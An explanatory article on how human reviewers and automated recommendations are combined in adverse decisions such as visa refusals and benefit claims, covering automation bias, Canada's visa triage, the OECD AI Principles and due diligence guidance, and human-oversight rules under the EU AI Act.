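# Human final decisions over automated recommendations in high-stakes systems

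## How automated recommendations and human final decisions are combined

Lenders, insurers, welfare offices, immigration departments and courts decide very large numbers of cases about people. Many now use software to sort or score the cases first, though a person often makes the final decision. This matters most for adverse decisions, which refuse, withdraw or restrict something important to someone, such as credit, medical care, benefits, work or liberty. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires effective human oversight of what it calls high-risk systems. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives hiring, law enforcement and health care as examples. The Act's duties apply to the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and to the deployer, which uses it.

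A human final decision protects an applicant only if the reviewer can see an error and has the time and authority to correct it, and some errors never reach a reviewer.

### One refused visa

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines accounts of visa applications alongside official documents on the software that sorts Canadian visitor visa applications. In one account, a traveller on his way to Japan needed a visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. Canada refused him, stating that "your assets and financial situation are insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". A friend posted the letter on Reddit and asked whether the sum was not enough. The friend added that the traveller had more money for the whole journey, but the form asked about the transit.

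Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) extended that software to all visitor visa applications from outside the country in January 2022 (IRCC, 2022). The software applies if-then rules to the applicant's form answers and documents. Officers wrote some of these rules, and machine learning derived others from past files. If an application counts as routine, the software approves eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the conditions for the visa. All other applications go to an officer for full review. In both cases, an officer then checks for security and criminal grounds for refusal, may reverse an automatic approval, and makes the final decision. The tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

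So a person refused the traveller, either after the software passed his file on for full review or after an officer reopened the software's approval of his eligibility. Applicants have no easy way to find out which. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari explains that the records applicants can get contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a part, and that there is no formal procedure for challenging it. Officers see neither the rules nor the system's analysis, according to the impact assessment that Das and colleagues examined. They also spend under two minutes on each application, according to internal figures cited by Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another immigration lawyer.

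An applicant who is refused can ask Canada's immigration department to reconsider or go to court. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, challenged an Ankara officer's refusal of his work permit in the Federal Court (2023). He argued that AI had contributed to the refusal through Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses files for officers. The judge rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

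### Sorting, recommending and deciding

Triage is automated sorting that determines which cases get attention, how much and in what order. A recommendation is a score, label or proposed outcome that software gives to whoever decides the case. The human reviewer is the person who must approve, change or reject the recommendation before it takes effect. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

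According to IRCC, its software triages files and approves the routine ones, but gives officers nothing that counts as a recommendation to refuse. This separation is hard to maintain, because an officer who knows that routine files skip full review can infer that the software did not classify the file in front of them as routine, even without seeing a score. Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers tend to look for reasons to refuse a file once the system has flagged it as high-risk. Her claim is plausible but so far unproven. She has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases, and nobody has yet independently reviewed whether the triage produces uneven outcomes.

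European data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, so it matters legally whether a person or a system made the decision. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that in a multi-stage process it is unclear which stage is "the decision", and that an early automated stage can rule out outcomes regardless of what a person does later. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, adds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation already contains choices about which data matter and what to infer from them. If the reviewer accepts the output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated.

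The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when the person's involvement improves the decisions, and effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses "oversight" more narrowly, for the role of someone who can intervene but whose action isn't required for each decision. In this sense, a clerk who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is part of the process rather than an overseer of it.

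### Four arrangements

In the most familiar design, the system scores every case and a person makes every decision. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017. It rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers decided between custody and rehabilitation. Because officers review every case, they can catch both harmless suspects with high scores and dangerous suspects with low scores. They will still miss any fact absent from both the file and the model. The drawback is that officers also see a score in every case, and according to the EDPS, the Durham officers frequently followed it. Where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to set up their oversight accordingly.

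In Canada's visa process, only a person may refuse an application, though software may approve some. An officer therefore has the chance to catch every unfounded refusal before it is issued. Wrong approvals get less scrutiny. Officers still handle visitor visa applications, but IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two schemes in which software completes some approvals by itself: the electronic travel authorisation and an emergency travel scheme for Ukrainians. If the software's rules let an ineligible traveller through in these schemes, no officer reviews the case. Such errors don't harm the applicant, but they may harm someone else.

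A rule that software may not reject anyone protects people much less when what they need is scarce. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model for distributing humanitarian aid, so far trained only on synthetic data, that follows a similar rule and may only queue households for human review. If the money runs out halfway down the queue, the households at the bottom go without, even though no one has refused them. Ranking errors can be large. Nowak cites the Novissi programme in Togo, which ranked households from mobile-phone data to reach the poorest 29% and excluded 53% of eligible households in its rural evaluation. Delay can have the same effect as a low rank. Das and colleagues quote an applicant who wanted her parents with her for a birth in November; a visa granted the following spring would have come too late.

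Other organisations let software choose which cases anyone examines. Legal Action Group reports that a British triage tool sorts reported marriages for possible investigation and that, since at least the end of 2021, staff have had to review each "red" referral by hand before deciding whether to investigate. The reviewer can clear a couple the software flagged wrongly, but never sees a sham marriage that the software did not rate red. Couples often see only a letter at the end, with no sign that software was involved.

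This kind of selection can also distort the record of irregularities, because investigators find them where they look. A group that the software flags often will show more irregularities than a group that behaves identically but is rarely flagged. Checking some of the cases that the software did not flag can help correct this. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends auditing a set share of decision logs, for example 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes in the sample.

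Finally, an organisation can let an interpretable model decide and have a person review challenges to its decisions. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, such as a table of points. European law allows fully automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, where a contract makes them necessary, or where legislation authorises them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that the safeguards may include a right to human intervention. The reviewer then sees only the errors that someone challenges. Few people appeal a wrong approval, and many people with a good case never appeal.

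MIDAS, a system run by Michigan's unemployment agency, shows what can happen when software acts unless someone objects. It flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. If no answer came, it charged them and began to take their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the system as a cautionary tale.

A readable model helps only the people who are allowed to read it. The Canadian visa model is a decision tree, a branching series of if-then questions. Canada's National Research Council suggested experimenting with more complex types such as neural networks, but IRCC, the immigration department, kept the tree because it could explain how the tree worked. A model that people cannot read would have needed a post-hoc explanation, which is an approximate account produced afterwards of why the model gave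 its output. However, IRCC keeps the tree's rules internal to prevent fraud, so applicants cannot check them or show that one produced a wrong result. This is one reason advocates of simple models in fields such as credit also want the models published.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for something and 1,000 of them are ineligible. Software flags 900 of the ineligible applicants and 450 of the 9,000 eligible ones, and a reviewer then looks at only the 1,350 flagged files. The software catches 90% of the ineligible applicants and wrongly flags only 5% of the eligible ones, but a third of its flags are wrong because eligible applicants outnumber ineligible ones by nine to one.

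A reviewer who accepts every flag refuses 450 eligible applicants. A more careful reviewer catches 60% of the wrong flags, so 270 of those applicants get through and 180 are still wrongly refused. This reviewer also clears 10% of the correct flags, which lets 90 ineligible applicants through. The software never flagged another 100, so 190 ineligible applicants get through in total.

| Reviewer | Flags overridden | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people approved |
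|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 0 | 450 | 100 |
| Catches 60% of wrong flags, clears 10% of correct ones | 360 | 180 | 190 |
| Overrides 360 flags at random (average result) | 360 | 330 | 340 |

A careful reviewer and one who overrides at random can have the same override rate, so that rate is weak evidence that anyone is reviewing well. The EDPS checklist suggests measuring both override frequency and error detection, and only error detection would distinguish these two reviewers.

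None of the reviewers in the table can catch the 100 ineligible applicants the software missed, because they read only the flagged files. At 15 minutes a file, the 1,350 flagged cases take 337.5 hours. Reading all 10,000 files at that rate would include the missed 100 but take 2,500 hours. If the organisation instead spread its 337.5 hours over every file, each would get about two minutes, which is roughly the time per Canadian visa application implied by Ziaie Moayyed's figures. Reviewing a random tenth of the unflagged files (865 files, another 216 hours) would be a reasonable way to estimate how many ineligible applicants the software misses, though it would catch only about ten of the 100.

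If the model decided alone and a person heard challenges, all 450 wrongly flagged applicants would be refused at first. If 100 of them objected, the other 350 would stay refused, however good the hearings were.

### Following too readily and too rarely

A reviewer who accepts every flag may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. In one flight simulation, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine because a faulty automated checklist advised it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which the reviewer does not look at contrary evidence within reach, from strong automation bias, in which the reviewer looks at it and follows the recommendation anyway.

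They illustrate the strong form with a loan officer whose applicant runs a small business with irregular but legitimate income. After reading the income records, the officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. The scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few people who earn this way, but defers to it because it has usually been right. The bias would have been weak if the officer had refused the loan because of the label without opening the records. This difference matters for the remedy, because requiring reviewers to open the records doesn't help someone who has already read them.

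Jovchevski and colleagues reject the objection that an unsure officer is sensible to defer to a system with a good record. They argue that misplaced trust is trust beyond what the system's actual reliability warrants, and that the officer's self-doubt does not change that reliability. This argument works for their loan officer, who knows about a specific gap in the data, but it is less persuasive for a reviewer who knows of no such gap and cannot tell the bad recommendation from the many good ones. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task that people cannot check.

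Automation bias can produce errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong flag, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no flag came. In the worked example, nobody had the files of the 100 unflagged applicants open, so the fault lies in the design rather than in an error of omission. The concept also excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload and deference under institutional pressure. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because the tools reduced their own professional risk. An officer with two minutes per file might accept every flag without any bias, and training about bias would not help that officer. A cap on caseload might help, as might a job description that expressly includes overriding the system. The EDPS checklist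 includes both.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, the tendency to disregard an automated recommendation even when following it would give better results. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article for the French data protection authority's research lab, describes forecasting experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts instead, even though these were wrong up to twice as often. In the worked example, a reviewer with algorithm aversion would clear correct flags. Correcting one failure can easily worsen the other. If a manager keeps warning reviewers that the software makes mistakes, they will probably override more correct flags as well as more wrong ones, unless they are also given a way to tell them apart.

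People who see a recommendation before forming a view tend to anchor on it, so changing the order may help. Barot prefers designs in which the system's suggestion comes after the person has considered the case, or in which person and system judge separately and a third party settles any disagreement. However, a reviewer who has already made up their mind may then dismiss the system. IRCC goes further and withholds the analysis from its officers altogether, which keeps scores from swaying them but also keeps them from noticing when a sorting rule is wrong.

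### Reasons for wanting a person to decide

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in an automated process could fill, including preserving a job and slowing the process down. They argue that lawmakers rarely specify which role they intend, and that nobody can judge whether the person is useful without knowing this.

The most common reason for giving a person the final decision is to catch errors, and the evidence that this works is mixed. An audit of Michigan's MIDAS found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, against 44% where a person had reviewed the case. That favours review, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still terrible. The case for review is harder to make where software is more accurate than people. In-Mind describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors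 who are right in 80%. The question is how often the doctors would recognise the tool's errors.

A person can also take account of individual circumstances. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions would adjust the estimate. This works only if the person can learn facts that the software lacked. The traveller with the four-hour layover had money that the form did not cover, so an officer reading the same form would know no more about it than a machine.

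The argument from dignity has a strong version and a weaker one. In the strong version, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. In the weaker version, the person matters because they can listen, explain and change their mind. A person who approves recommendations without considering them satisfies the strong version at most. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, reviewed in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. They argue that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply, a requirement that an automated system could not meet by becoming more accurate.

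Accountability is another reason to have a human make the final decision, since somebody must then give reasons and answer for the result. But an organisation can abuse this by keeping a person in place mainly to take the blame. In-Mind warns that a reviewer with no real power can also make the public trust a system more without making it any better. In the Canadian visa process, Ziaie Moayyed finds real accountability mostly in the Federal Court, where someone finally has to look at the application and the refusal together and justify the refusal. For most of her clients who are refused despite a complete application, this costly route is the only one left.

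## The OECD AI Principles and their 2026 guidance for companies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. Better known as the OECD AI Principles, it was the first AI standard agreed between governments. It contains five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI and five recommendations for government policy. Canada has committed itself to the principles, under which people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output.

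All 38 OECD members adhere to the Recommendation on AI. Eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had joined them by December 2023, according to a review the OECD (2024) prepared for its governing Council. With the EU, the Recommendation had 47 adherents in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Saudi Arabia joined later, and Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* reports ten adhering non-member countries.

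Governments that adhere to the OECD AI Principles make a political commitment that is not legally binding, though the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out. Under the Principles, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, yet applicants refused a Canadian visa have no easy way to learn whether software sorted their files. The immigration department could reply that the Principles only call for information "appropriate to the context", and that secrecy helps it prevent fraud. The Principles set up no body to settle such disputes.

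The OECD Council has revised the text twice, rewriting the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and amending the principles themselves in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, compared the 2019 and 2024 versions and found that "human agency and oversight" had replaced "human determination". The Council also added risks from misuse and from uses outside a system's intended purpose, and expanded the passage on overriding, repairing or shutting down harmful systems.

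The first of these changes may have weakened the case for a human final decision. "Determination" suggests that a person decides the outcome, while "oversight" can describe someone who watches and occasionally steps in.

### A benefits office that follows the Principles

The OECD AI Principles address all "AI actors", including organisations that deploy or operate AI. Suppose a city uses software to assess claims for housing benefit. A hotel worker who has earned almost nothing since September applies in November. The software calculates her yearly income as if she earned her summer wages all year, finds it above the limit and recommends refusal. The Principles apply to both the city and the firm that built the software.

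Under Principle 1.2, AI actors should protect human rights, fairness and privacy with safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". For the city, this means giving an officer access to the worker's monthly payslips and the authority to grant the benefit. The word "capacity" is weak, and an officer who could step in but hardly ever does might satisfy it. A city that took the principle seriously would also give the officer enough time for each claim. The 2024 addition on unintended uses is also relevant. If the city bought the software only to put claims in order, and busy staff began to treat a low rank as grounds for refusal, the city would need a way to notice and stop this.

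Under Principle 1.3, the refusal letter should tell the worker that software assessed her claim, which data and factors led to the result, and how she can dispute it. "We estimated your yearly income from your pay in June, July and August" would show her the mistake at once, while "Your income is too high" would be useless to her. The OECD asks for plain information about data and logic only "where feasible and useful", but it does not limit the information people need for a challenge in this way. So on a close reading, a city whose model is too complex to explain should still give her something she can contest, such as the income figure it used.

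Principle 1.4 calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Here "override" applies to the whole system, not a single recommendation. If the software misreads a seasonal worker's pay, correcting that one decision won't stop it from making the same error with other seasonal workers. Michigan's MIDAS would have kept producing false fraud findings no matter how many people won their appeals. The city therefore needs a named official who can suspend the automated assessments, enough staff to handle claims by hand in the meantime, and a contract that requires the firm to fix the fault.

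Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable according to their roles. They should be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind an output, and should manage risks throughout the system's life. The city would therefore record, for each claim, the data used, the software's version and recommendation, the name of the person who decided and the reason for any override. Without such records, it could correct the hotel worker's claim but would struggle to find the other seasonal workers it had wrongly refused.

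### What the Principles leave open

The Principles do not require a person to make every adverse decision, so a lawyer could defend any of three designs as consistent with them. The city could have an officer sign every refusal. It could let a published table of points decide claims and have staff hear challenges. It could even let a model that nobody can interpret refuse claims, provided the city sent out post-hoc explanations and offered an appeal.

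They also set no standard for real review. They specify no minimum time per case, no training and no test of whether reviewers catch mistakes. A reviewer who accepts every flag could therefore count as providing human oversight, just like one who catches most of the wrong flags.

Some vagueness is unavoidable in a text that covers every use of AI in dozens of legal systems. Requiring a person to approve every refusal would make sense for housing benefit but little sense for a spam filter. But qualifiers such as "appropriate to the context" largely let the organisation that runs the system and pays for the reviewers decide what is appropriate.

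The Principles also give no guidance on choosing between a human reviewer and an interpretable model. An interpretable model such as a published table of points would let the hotel worker see how the city calculated her income, but the city would still refuse her unless the table's designers had accounted for seasonal work. An officer might notice the problem without a rule for seasonal work, but might also trust the score and miss it. The principle on oversight supports using the officer and the one on explanation supports using the table, but the OECD says only that its principles are complementary and that readers should consider them as a whole.

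### Six steps for companies

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* to help companies put the Principles into practice. The guidance combines the Principles with the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older voluntary code of business conduct. Due diligence here means finding, preventing and accounting for the harm that a company causes or is involved in, including through its suppliers and customers. It covers risks to people, society and the environment, and only incidentally risks to the company.

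The Guidance is for suppliers of data, money and equipment, companies that develop or operate AI, and companies that use it. A bank or private insurer that refuses people with the help of software is in the last group. In the housing example, the Guidance applies mainly to the software firm, since the city is not a company. The table applies the Guidance's six steps to that firm, with illustrative examples in the right-hand column.

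| Step | What the company should do | The housing benefit software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed | Put responsible conduct into its policies and management | Make a senior manager responsible for wrongful refusals |
| 2. Identify and assess | Find possible harms and rank them by severity and likelihood | Test the software on claimants with irregular pay |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate | Stop causing harm and reduce the risk of more | Correct the income calculation and build in a way to suspend refusals |
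| 4. Track | Check whether these measures work | Measure how many refusals the city later reverses, and for whom |
| 5. Communicate | Publish the main risks and what it did about them | Tell the city and claimants' groups about known errors |
| 6. Remedy | Help to put right the harm it caused or contributed to | Help the city find and repay everyone affected |

Severity in the second step depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. The OECD's example of a harm with wide reach is close to the housing case. In that example, biased recommendations from an AI system in a government welfare service lead to the cancellation of aid for thousands of families. The OECD also lists decisions on access to essential services, including health care and credit, among the uses that existing frameworks treat as potentially high-risk.

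The advice on human oversight is spread across the second and third steps. Developers should examine how people will use and oversee the system's output. They should make the appeal process and human review of significant decisions traceable, and let users and others affected report problems and appeal outcomes. They should also have a quick way to disengage or deactivate a system that fails. This advice is more concrete than the Principles, but it sets no test for whether a reviewer does the job well. The OECD presents these measures as examples and says not all of them will suit every situation.

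The OECD warns in its Guidance that requiring a model to be explainable can make it less accurate, because developers may have to reduce the variables to a set small enough for people to understand. The requirement can also raise costs, which are a particular burden for small firms. But the OECD suggests that a company that consults doctors and patients may find that they value interpretability more than a marginal gain in accuracy. The amount of accuracy lost with a simpler model has to be measured and can differ from one use to another. The Guidance gives no figures for it.

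### Complaints and remedies

Whether the software firm owes the hotel worker a remedy depends on how the firm was involved in the harm. The OECD expects a company that causes harm to stop the harm and remedy it. A company that contributes substantially should end its contribution, remedy its share and press its business partners to do better. If the harm is only linked to the company's products through a business partner, the company should use its influence on that partner but need not provide the remedy itself.

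A firm that sold the city software for deciding claims, without testing it on irregular incomes or offering any way to correct it, would probably be contributing to the harm. It would have a stronger case that it was not contributing if it had sold a tool for putting claims in order, with a clear warning, and the city had used it to refuse people in a way the firm could not have foreseen. The OECD makes a similar distinction in a scenario about software that monitors employees. The seller contributes to the harm if it supplies a company already fined for union busting, but not if a university obtains the software for research and then secretly monitors its own staff.

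A remedy is meant to put people where they would have been without the harm. For the hotel worker, that means the missed benefit and perhaps compensation for costs caused by unpaid rent. The OECD's list of remedies also includes apologies and measures to prevent the harm from happening again, up to shutting the system down. The OECD mentions courts, ombudspersons, companies' own complaint procedures and independent audits of algorithms as ways to obtain a remedy.

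Another route is a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and handles complaints under them. Anyone may bring a case against a company. The office then offers mediation or conciliation, must issue a final statement, and may make recommendations. The procedure is consensual, so a firm that refuses to pay mainly risks bad publicity. The worker could complain about the software firm, but to get her benefit she would still have to challenge the city's refusal under domestic law.

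### Objections and the case for voluntary guidance

OECD Watch, a network that represents civil society in the OECD's work on business conduct, finds the Guidance useful but disappointing. It welcomes the six steps, the coverage of AI users as well as developers, and the emphasis on consulting the people affected. Its main complaint is that the OECD does not set out, with detailed examples, the wide range of harms AI can cause. This omission matters for human review because a proper list could have included automation bias, and a company that works through the six steps without such a list may never think to test for it.

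OECD Watch also objects that the Guidance does not name governments as users and potential misusers of AI. The welfare example shows that the OECD had public services in mind, but the Guidance has no section on how a company should vet a government customer. This matters a great deal for adverse decisions, because a government is often the only place to apply for a visa or a benefit. A third objection is that the OECD only hints at the weaknesses of other AI laws and standards, particularly on remedies and on consulting the people affected.

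A harsher response from the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, calls the Guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". TUAC overstates its case when it says the Guidance makes no reference to the risks that workplace AI poses to workers, because the scenario about monitoring software ends with an employer dismissing people it believes are organising a union. Its criticism about workers' power is stronger, because the OECD wants companies to consult workers about how to reduce risks but does not give workers a binding say.

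The OECD defends voluntary principles by arguing that governments can adapt them to national conditions and introduce them at a manageable pace. It also says the Guidance helps companies deal with a growing number of rules, since each step refers to the matching provisions in other frameworks. A company that follows it may avoid expensive changes when it enters a new market, and may win the trust of customers and investors. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, accepts that critics have found gaps in the Guidance but still thinks every company should use it, because it covers something that existing frameworks leave out.

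The argument from flexibility is reasonable, especially for countries that have no AI law. The argument from trust is weaker for adverse decisions, because the software firm's customer is the city, which may tolerate some unwarranted refusals if it is short of money. The hotel worker is the one who needs the system to be trustworthy, and she cannot take her claim to a competitor.

### A definition that passed into law

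The Principles have influenced law most clearly through their definition of an AI system. Since November 2023, the OECD has counted a machine-based system as AI if it "infers" from its input how to produce outputs that can affect the physical world or a virtual one. Those outputs include recommendations and decisions as well as predictions and content, and nobody need have stated the system's objectives explicitly. AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

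According to the OECD's 2024 review, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the updated definition. The OECD is a little more cautious in the Guidance, where it says that these two texts, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the guide of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN either adopt the definition, refer to it or depart from it only slightly.

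The definition includes recommendations, so having a person sign the final decision does not by itself take an organisation's software outside the scope of such a law. It is less clear which software the word "infers" excludes. Canada's visa software should count, because machine learning derived some of its rules from past files. A points table that officials wrote entirely by hand is harder to classify.

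There is less evidence that the principles on oversight and challenge have changed how organisations treat people. The OECD's review counted 41 adherents with a national AI strategy and cited a database of 1,020 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. National contacts report these initiatives themselves, and a count of policies cannot show whether it became easier for people to contest a refusal. The AI Act goes further than the Principles because its Article 14 sets binding duties on human oversight.

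The Principles and the AI Act also use "deploy" differently. In the Principles, deploying a system means making it available for use, which the software firm does in the housing example. Under the AI Act, the deployer would be the city.

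## The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight

Suppose the same city receives more applications for housing benefit than its staff can process, and buys a tool that ranks them. A model trained on past applications estimates how badly each household needs the money, and officers work down the list from the top. The hotel worker is near the bottom because the tool makes the same mistake about her summer wages. The tool has not refused her, and an officer will make the final decision if one ever reaches her file. It is still almost certainly a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the Act's rules on human oversight will apply to it.

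### Why a ranking tool is high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that EU safety law already covers and an outside body has to check. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or firms acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count housing benefits as essential. One of their examples, a system very similar to the city's tool, assesses applications for income support and ranks them when money or staff time is short, which affects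 when people get paid and whether they get anything.

Another example is a tool that distributes scarce home-care hours among people who already qualify for them. Including it under point 5(a) stretches the wording a little, since it doesn't evaluate eligibility and doesn't obviously grant anything. A court might read the point more narrowly.

The Commission also considers a tool high-risk if it flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even if a case handler investigates every flag. The rules are more lenient for lenders, because Annex III covers systems that score people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Someone who loses a loan because of a wrong fraud flag may therefore have none of the protections described below.

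### Four exemptions and the rule on profiling

The software firm could still argue that its tool is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III if it meets any one of four conditions, on the theory that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The examples in the table come from the draft guidelines.

| Exemption | A system that could qualify | What would rule it out |
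|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files scanned documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Scoring or ranking the documents, or labelling some "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Polishes the wording of a manager's completed promotion report | Proposing a materially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finds completed eligibility checks that differ from earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
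| Preparatory task | Gives an officer the legal provisions that apply | Evaluating the case or recommending an outcome |

The ranking tool fails all four. It runs before any officer has done anything, and its rank is an evaluation of the case.

The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Some of its distinctions are subtle. A chatbot that tells a case handler how old an applicant is can be exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. A tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on health benefits can also be exempt, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This last exemption is questionable because it depends on case handlers opening the reports. A busy case handler will be tempted not to, which is the weak form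 of automation bias, and a summary that omits the decisive sentence can then cause a claim to fail.

A tool that meets one of the conditions still loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Estimating a household's need is profiling, so the firm's argument would fail anyway. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling. The rule applies only to uses on the Annex III list, so a shop that profiles its customers to choose advertisements isn't running a high-risk system.

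The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, shortened the database entry. Providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for the exemption there, so a claimants' group that suspects a mistake will have less information. National authorities can still request the full assessment and can fine a firm that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

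### Adding a person does not change the category

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's classification depends on what the provider intends it to be used for. Having an officer decide every application doesn't change that purpose, so the Commission rejects the argument that it makes the firm's tool harmless. The officer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

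The Act is right not to treat a system as low-risk just because a human signs off on its output. If it did, nearly every tool that makes recommendations could avoid its high-risk requirements, and the rules on automation bias would not apply to the systems they were written for.

Splitting the tool into modules would not help the firm either. Suppose one module reads income from payslips, a second estimates need and a third sorts the list. The Commission would assess all three as one system, even though the first looks procedural on its own, because their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. A module is exempt only if it is separable and doesn't feed into the assessment of a case.

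A disclaimer is not enough if the firm's sales material promotes the excluded use. If the city ranked applications with a general office assistant whose maker had clearly excluded high-risk uses, the city itself could become the provider and take on the provider's much heavier duties.

These readings are not final. The Commission released the draft on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on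 what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

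They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for faults. The firm should therefore tell the city that its tool projects yearly income from recent pay, and how large the error can be for people with irregular work. For monitoring, the city might need a monthly count of where seasonal workers rank, because an officer who sees one file at a time cannot tell when a whole group is ranked at the bottom.

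Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations to human decision-makers. A training module or an on-screen warning might satisfy this requirement. The wording does not require a firm to show that trained overseers catch more errors.

The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. A rank of 812 out of 1,000 could mean that the tool estimated a low need, or that it had too little data to make a good estimate. An officer who can't tell the difference won't know which low-ranked files deserve a closer look. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools and methods but doesn't require an interpretable model, so a post-hoc explanation may be enough.

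Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is straightforward when the software recommends refusing an application and the officer has the file open. It is harder when the software ranks applicants, because an officer can move someone up the list only after something draws attention to that person. A city using such a ranking could help officers find applicants who may be ranked too low by giving them a few files from the bottom of the list each day, or by letting applicants report that their income has fallen.

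Finally, the people overseeing the system must be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving, but stopping a benefits queue leaves people without rent money. The city's safe state would therefore be to process applications in order of arrival until the firm has repaired the tool.

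### Overseeing a system and deciding a case

Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't require a person to decide or even look at every case. A city that uses software to assess benefit applications could have an officer decide each one. It could also let the software grant and refuse benefits while a supervisor watches the figures, checks a sample of decisions and can stop the system. Article 14 alone would not rule out the second arrangement, though EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

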